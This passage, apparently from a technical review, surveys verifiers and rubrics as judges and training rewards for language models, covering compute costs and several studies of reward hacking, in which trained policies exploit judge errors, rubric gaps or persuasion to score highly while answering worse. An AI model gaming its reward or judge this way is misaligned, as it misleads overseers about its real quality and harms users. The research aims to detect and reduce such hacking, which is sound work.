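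When a verifier guides a solution step by step, the compute it uses also depends on how often it checks. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that a discriminative verifier's scores often barely changed over two steps. Suppose a solution has 24 steps, and the search keeps four partial solutions and tries four continuations of each. Checking after every third step instead of every step cuts the number of scores from 384 to 128. It also halves the number of steps the model writes, from 384 to 192, because the search drops weak branches before extending the others.

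A strong mathematics model solved about 88% of 500 MATH problems when the verifier checked every third step. Checking every step used about four times the compute and solved 87.5%. A weaker model did best on the same problems when the verifier checked every step, presumably because it was more likely to make a mistake between checks.

### Paying for a rubric

A rubric has an initial cost that a free rationale doesn't have. If *W* is the cost of writing it, *m* the number of criteria and *d* the cost of one decision, all measured in solution-lengths, then generating and judging *S* answers costs

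$$C = W + S(1 + m d)$$

Suppose writing a rubric takes as much compute as generating 20 answers, and checking an answer against each of the rubric's ten criteria takes a tenth as much as generating one. Writing the rubric, then generating and judging 16 answers, takes as much compute as generating 52 answers, and the rubric accounts for 38% of that. For 1,000 answers to the same question, the total is 2,020 and the rubric's share is 1%. A detailed rubric is therefore easier to justify when it will be used for many answers. If every question needs its own rubric and gets only one answer, writing the rubric may take more compute than judging the answer.

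Judging each criterion in a separate request costs less than the number of requests suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, with GPT-5.6 Luna, it cost about 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once, and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 1.6 times as much. The extra cost may be reasonable for long records, where judging several criteria together lowers accuracy. For short texts, a small decision model that reads the whole rubric and writes nothing is far cheaper.

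An LLM judge also has to read the rubric again for every answer. *RubriX* (2026) points out that the compute this takes rises with the number of levels in the rubric and the length of their descriptions. The rubric and the answer must both fit in the model's input. In one test, a Qwen3-8B judge with room for about 32,000 tokens could hold at most 20 levels of 1,500 tokens each.

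## Using verifiers and rubrics as training rewards

When a judge supplies the reward in training, its mistakes shape the answers the policy writes next, so a rare mistake can become common. Mistakes in selecting among finished answers affect only that selection.

Suppose a judge scores 99% of a policy's answers correctly and gives top marks to the other 1%, which are poor. It looks excellent on a fixed test. In GRPO with eight answers per group, at first about 8% of groups contain an overrated answer. Each of these answers gets a large advantage, so the policy produces more like it. Once they make up 10% of the output, 57% of groups contain at least one, and the change speeds up. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

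### The typical curve

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in a Qwen3-8B policy they trained on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

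The stronger judge can also be wrong. A judge that is always too strict would lower the whole curve without making it turn downwards, but this test can't rule out errors that change as the policy changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a more controlled testbed, which gives the judge known biases so that researchers can study when a policy exploits them.

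### A more accurate judge can be a worse reward

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with answer-only judges, which just name their choice. The reference was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the answer-only judges did at every size tested. But when both kinds of judge were used to train policies, the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

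With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961 points on an Elo scale based on pairwise wins. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge scored 542. However, the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, the answer-only judges by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO. A follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

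In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that policies trained with reasoning judges kept high scores from the reference model. Judges that scored without reasoning led to the usual curve, even when they received rubrics from the reference model. However, the high scores are not evidence of better answers, because some generative judges, including the reference model, had accepted outputs that contained no answer.

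The two studies also trained their reasoning judges differently. Liu's team first trained its judges to imitate the reference model's reasoning and found this step essential. Raychev's reference model produced no reasoning to imitate. This difference may explain why only Liu's policies kept scoring well with the reference model.

### Rubrics compared with direct scores

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether scoring with a rubric makes a better reward than an overall score given without one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the main rubric method, the judge reads the criteria for the question and gives the whole answer a single score from 1 to 10. The table shows results on 1,000 held-out HealthBench questions.

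| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The best rubric method beat direct scoring by 12 points. A reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 of those points, and turning it into criteria added the other 4.2. Using the same general criteria for every question did worse than writing a rubric for each one, which fits the earlier evidence about general criteria.

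GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the final answers, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. This is less of a problem for the results on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, where rubric training improved on direct scoring by up to 7% in relative terms.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A policy can exploit the judge by getting credit for criteria it hasn't met, or exploit the rubric by meeting every criterion with a poor answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately.

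To find judge errors, one study took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often: they credited answers that met only part of a requirement, only implied a required statement, or addressed the general topic but not the specific claim. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

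The team also found a way to detect the decline without a stronger judge. They had the policy write answers given the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and indicated nearly the same stopping time.

Even with a better judge, training improved answers by the rubric's criteria but made them worse in other ways. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric. Without it, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On 7-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

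The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% on checking that claims are true or that unwanted content is absent. After training, the policy met more of the criteria for what to include (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those for accuracy and unwanted content. The imbalance in weights is a plausible cause of the longer, less accurate answers, but the evidence is correlational because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on a better-balanced rubric.

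### Cheap points and the one that matters

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another cause, adding up criteria. Training a Qwen3-4B policy on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, about whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given a prompt that mentioned only a baby's fever, the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

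The reward had a weakness even before any training. It rose by 7.3 points when an answer named a relevant item without analysing it, but fell by only 0.9 when the key recommendation was deleted.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a rubric has four criteria of equal weight: recognise the emergency, tell the user to call an ambulance, recommend rest and recommend fluids. An answer that omits only the ambulance scores 3/4 if each criterion's points are added separately. If the first two criteria form one group and the last two another, it scores 1/2. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the answer does something specified, such as delaying urgent care.

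Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. The full method scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones, better than ordinary rubric training on both measures but far below the untrained model's 54.1 on the main decision. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers avoided this problem and ended above the untrained model on the physicians' criteria.

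The damage also depends on the subject. Two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine and the rubric-trained model in writing and dialogue, but they disagreed with each other in science.

### Excellent answers and merely good ones

As a policy improves, the judge has to compare better and better answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that this is where its errors do the most harm. Suppose true quality and the judge's scores are both spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average true quality after ideal training is then

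$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

where *u* is the judge's score, *q*(*u*) is the true quality of answers with that score, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets 0.7%. A judge that confuses excellent and good answers therefore does far more damage than one that confuses bad and terrible ones. This result is a proof about an idealized case.

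To test the idea, the team had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each question and refine it over several rounds by looking for differences between two strong answers. The refined rubrics made finer distinctions, such as whether a medical answer asks for the urgent scan that would confirm the diagnosis. The policy started from Qwen3-8B-Base, and the win rates are against a stronger version of the same model.

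| Rubric for health questions | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four excellent, more varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later. Refinement also raised the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of strong answers from 40.3% to between 47.9% and 49.2%, counting ties as errors. Refining on the varied pairs produced the better policy but slightly lower accuracy, so accuracy on strong answers doesn't fully explain policy quality. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, so the win rates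 may be biased, though the HealthBench scores show the same pattern.

### Dropping criteria at random

Refining rubrics takes work for every question. Yang's team, who recorded the curve described above, instead changed how training uses existing rubrics. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random share of the criteria at each step when it calculates the reward. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

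The method makes a lead on one criterion less reliable than a lead spread across several. Suppose one answer leads by 3 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of three. If training drops each criterion half the time, both leads average 1.5 points, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and about 0.87 for the second. The broader improvement therefore gives training a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

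The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |

Dropout slowed the decline in scores more than it raised their peak. On science questions, with half the criteria dropped, the larger policy still fell 16.4 points from its best score, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse, perhaps because it increased the reward for meeting criteria the policy was already exploiting.

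Randomly dropping criteria during training works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria express the same requirement and training drops each independently half the time, all three disappear together in only one step out of eight. Dropping them as a group removes the requirement in half the steps, which improved scores further. But the stronger judge also used rubrics, so these scores don't show whether dropout helps with faults that the rubrics leave out.

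### Criteria that change with the policy

A fixed rubric also stops being useful when every answer meets it, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a system that writes new criteria after seeing the policy's current answers. Its rubric writer earns more for criteria that divide those answers. If a share *v* of them meet a criterion, the reward is proportional to

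$$v(1 - v)$$

which is 0.25 when half the answers meet it and 0 when all or none do. A trivial difference in style could divide the answers just as well, so the writer also trains on answers with a known ranking. The system alternates between updating the rubric writer and updating the policy.

The paper trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with several rewards. AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, measures win rates on open-ended requests.

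| Reward | Its accuracy on RM-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 38.5% | 9.0% |
| Discriminative verifier, 27 billion parameters | 67.7% | 50.6% | 15.3% |
| Discriminative verifier, 70 billion | 85.2% | 35.2% | 10.3% |
| Fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model | – | 58.5% | 15.7% |
| DynamicRubric, 8 billion | 69.8% | 67.1% | 21.0% |

The most accurate verifier on RM-Bench produced the weakest trained policy on both tests. Both rubric methods beat both discriminative verifiers, although the fixed rubrics' lead on Arena-Hard was small. The comparison doesn't include a verifier that writes a free-form rationale.

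In a further round of training, an updated rubric writer improved the policy more than the previous version did, which supports the idea that criteria go out of date. *CARE* (2026), which attributes reward hacking to flawed criteria or incomplete coverage, similarly recommends updating rubrics as new problems appear.

### Rewarding agreement with a reference answer

When a reference answer exists, the verifier has a much narrower task. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier that takes the question, the end of the candidate answer and an expert's reference answer as input. It judges whether the two answers match but writes no rationale. The reward can be either this verdict or the probability the verifier assigns to it. Simple matching rules often fail at this task. Only 45.4% of the team's college-level questions had a single numerical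 answer that a rule could check.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, learned from questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics. With one training algorithm, it answered 24.2% of test questions correctly when the reward came from a matching rule, 27.3% when it came from the verifier's yes-or-no verdict, and 31.2% when it came from the verifier's probability. With another algorithm, the verdict and the probability gave almost the same result (29.1% and 29.0%), so using the probability doesn't help with every algorithm.

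The policy's accuracy fell from 26.2% after 20,000 training examples to 16.9% after 100,000 when the matching rule supplied the reward, but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% when the verifier did. The same model graded the tests and supplied the verifier's training labels, so a shared mistake could inflate the verifier's results, although the grading model agreed closely with GPT-4o.

### What companies report using

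Companies have published accounts of several such rewards. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot trained a reference-based verifier for mathematics on about 800,000 examples for Kimi k1.5. Zhang and colleagues cite its successor, Kimi K2, as an example of rubric rewards, in which a model critiques answers and weighs the criteria itself. DeepSeek trained the proof writer in DeepSeekMath-V2 using its verifier's scores as the reward.

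Tencent uses a model trained with DynamicRubric for all AI answers in WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In live tests, the model increased search volume and time spent compared with the previous model. Those figures measure use rather than correctness and don't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

### Repairing a rubric or a free-writing judge

A rubric can't penalise a fault that nobody listed, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far a policy can decline as a result. But a person can read the criteria, see what is missing and add it. In the experiments in this section, regrouping the criteria recovered part of the loss, and refining them delayed the decline. Models made those changes, however, so the experiments don't show whether people could add missing criteria before a policy exploits the gaps.

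A judge that writes free-form critiques can identify faults that nobody foresaw. When the panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model, which is evidence that an overall judgment can catch what a rubric omits. But the policy had never trained against that overall judgment, so the result doesn't show that such a judgment would stay reliable as a reward. Liu and colleagues measured the risk that a policy learns to persuade the judge. Their judges' prompt included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores, but the rule didn't prevent such persuasion.

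Such a judge is probably also harder to repair, because it has no list of criteria to correct and developers have to change its prompt or retrain it. None of these studies measures that difference. Rubrics don't remove the risk of persuasion, since a language model still decides whether each criterion is met. RationaleRM's training on experts' reasons led to a better creative-writing policy than outcome-only training, but that result doesn't show whether the judge became harder to persuade.
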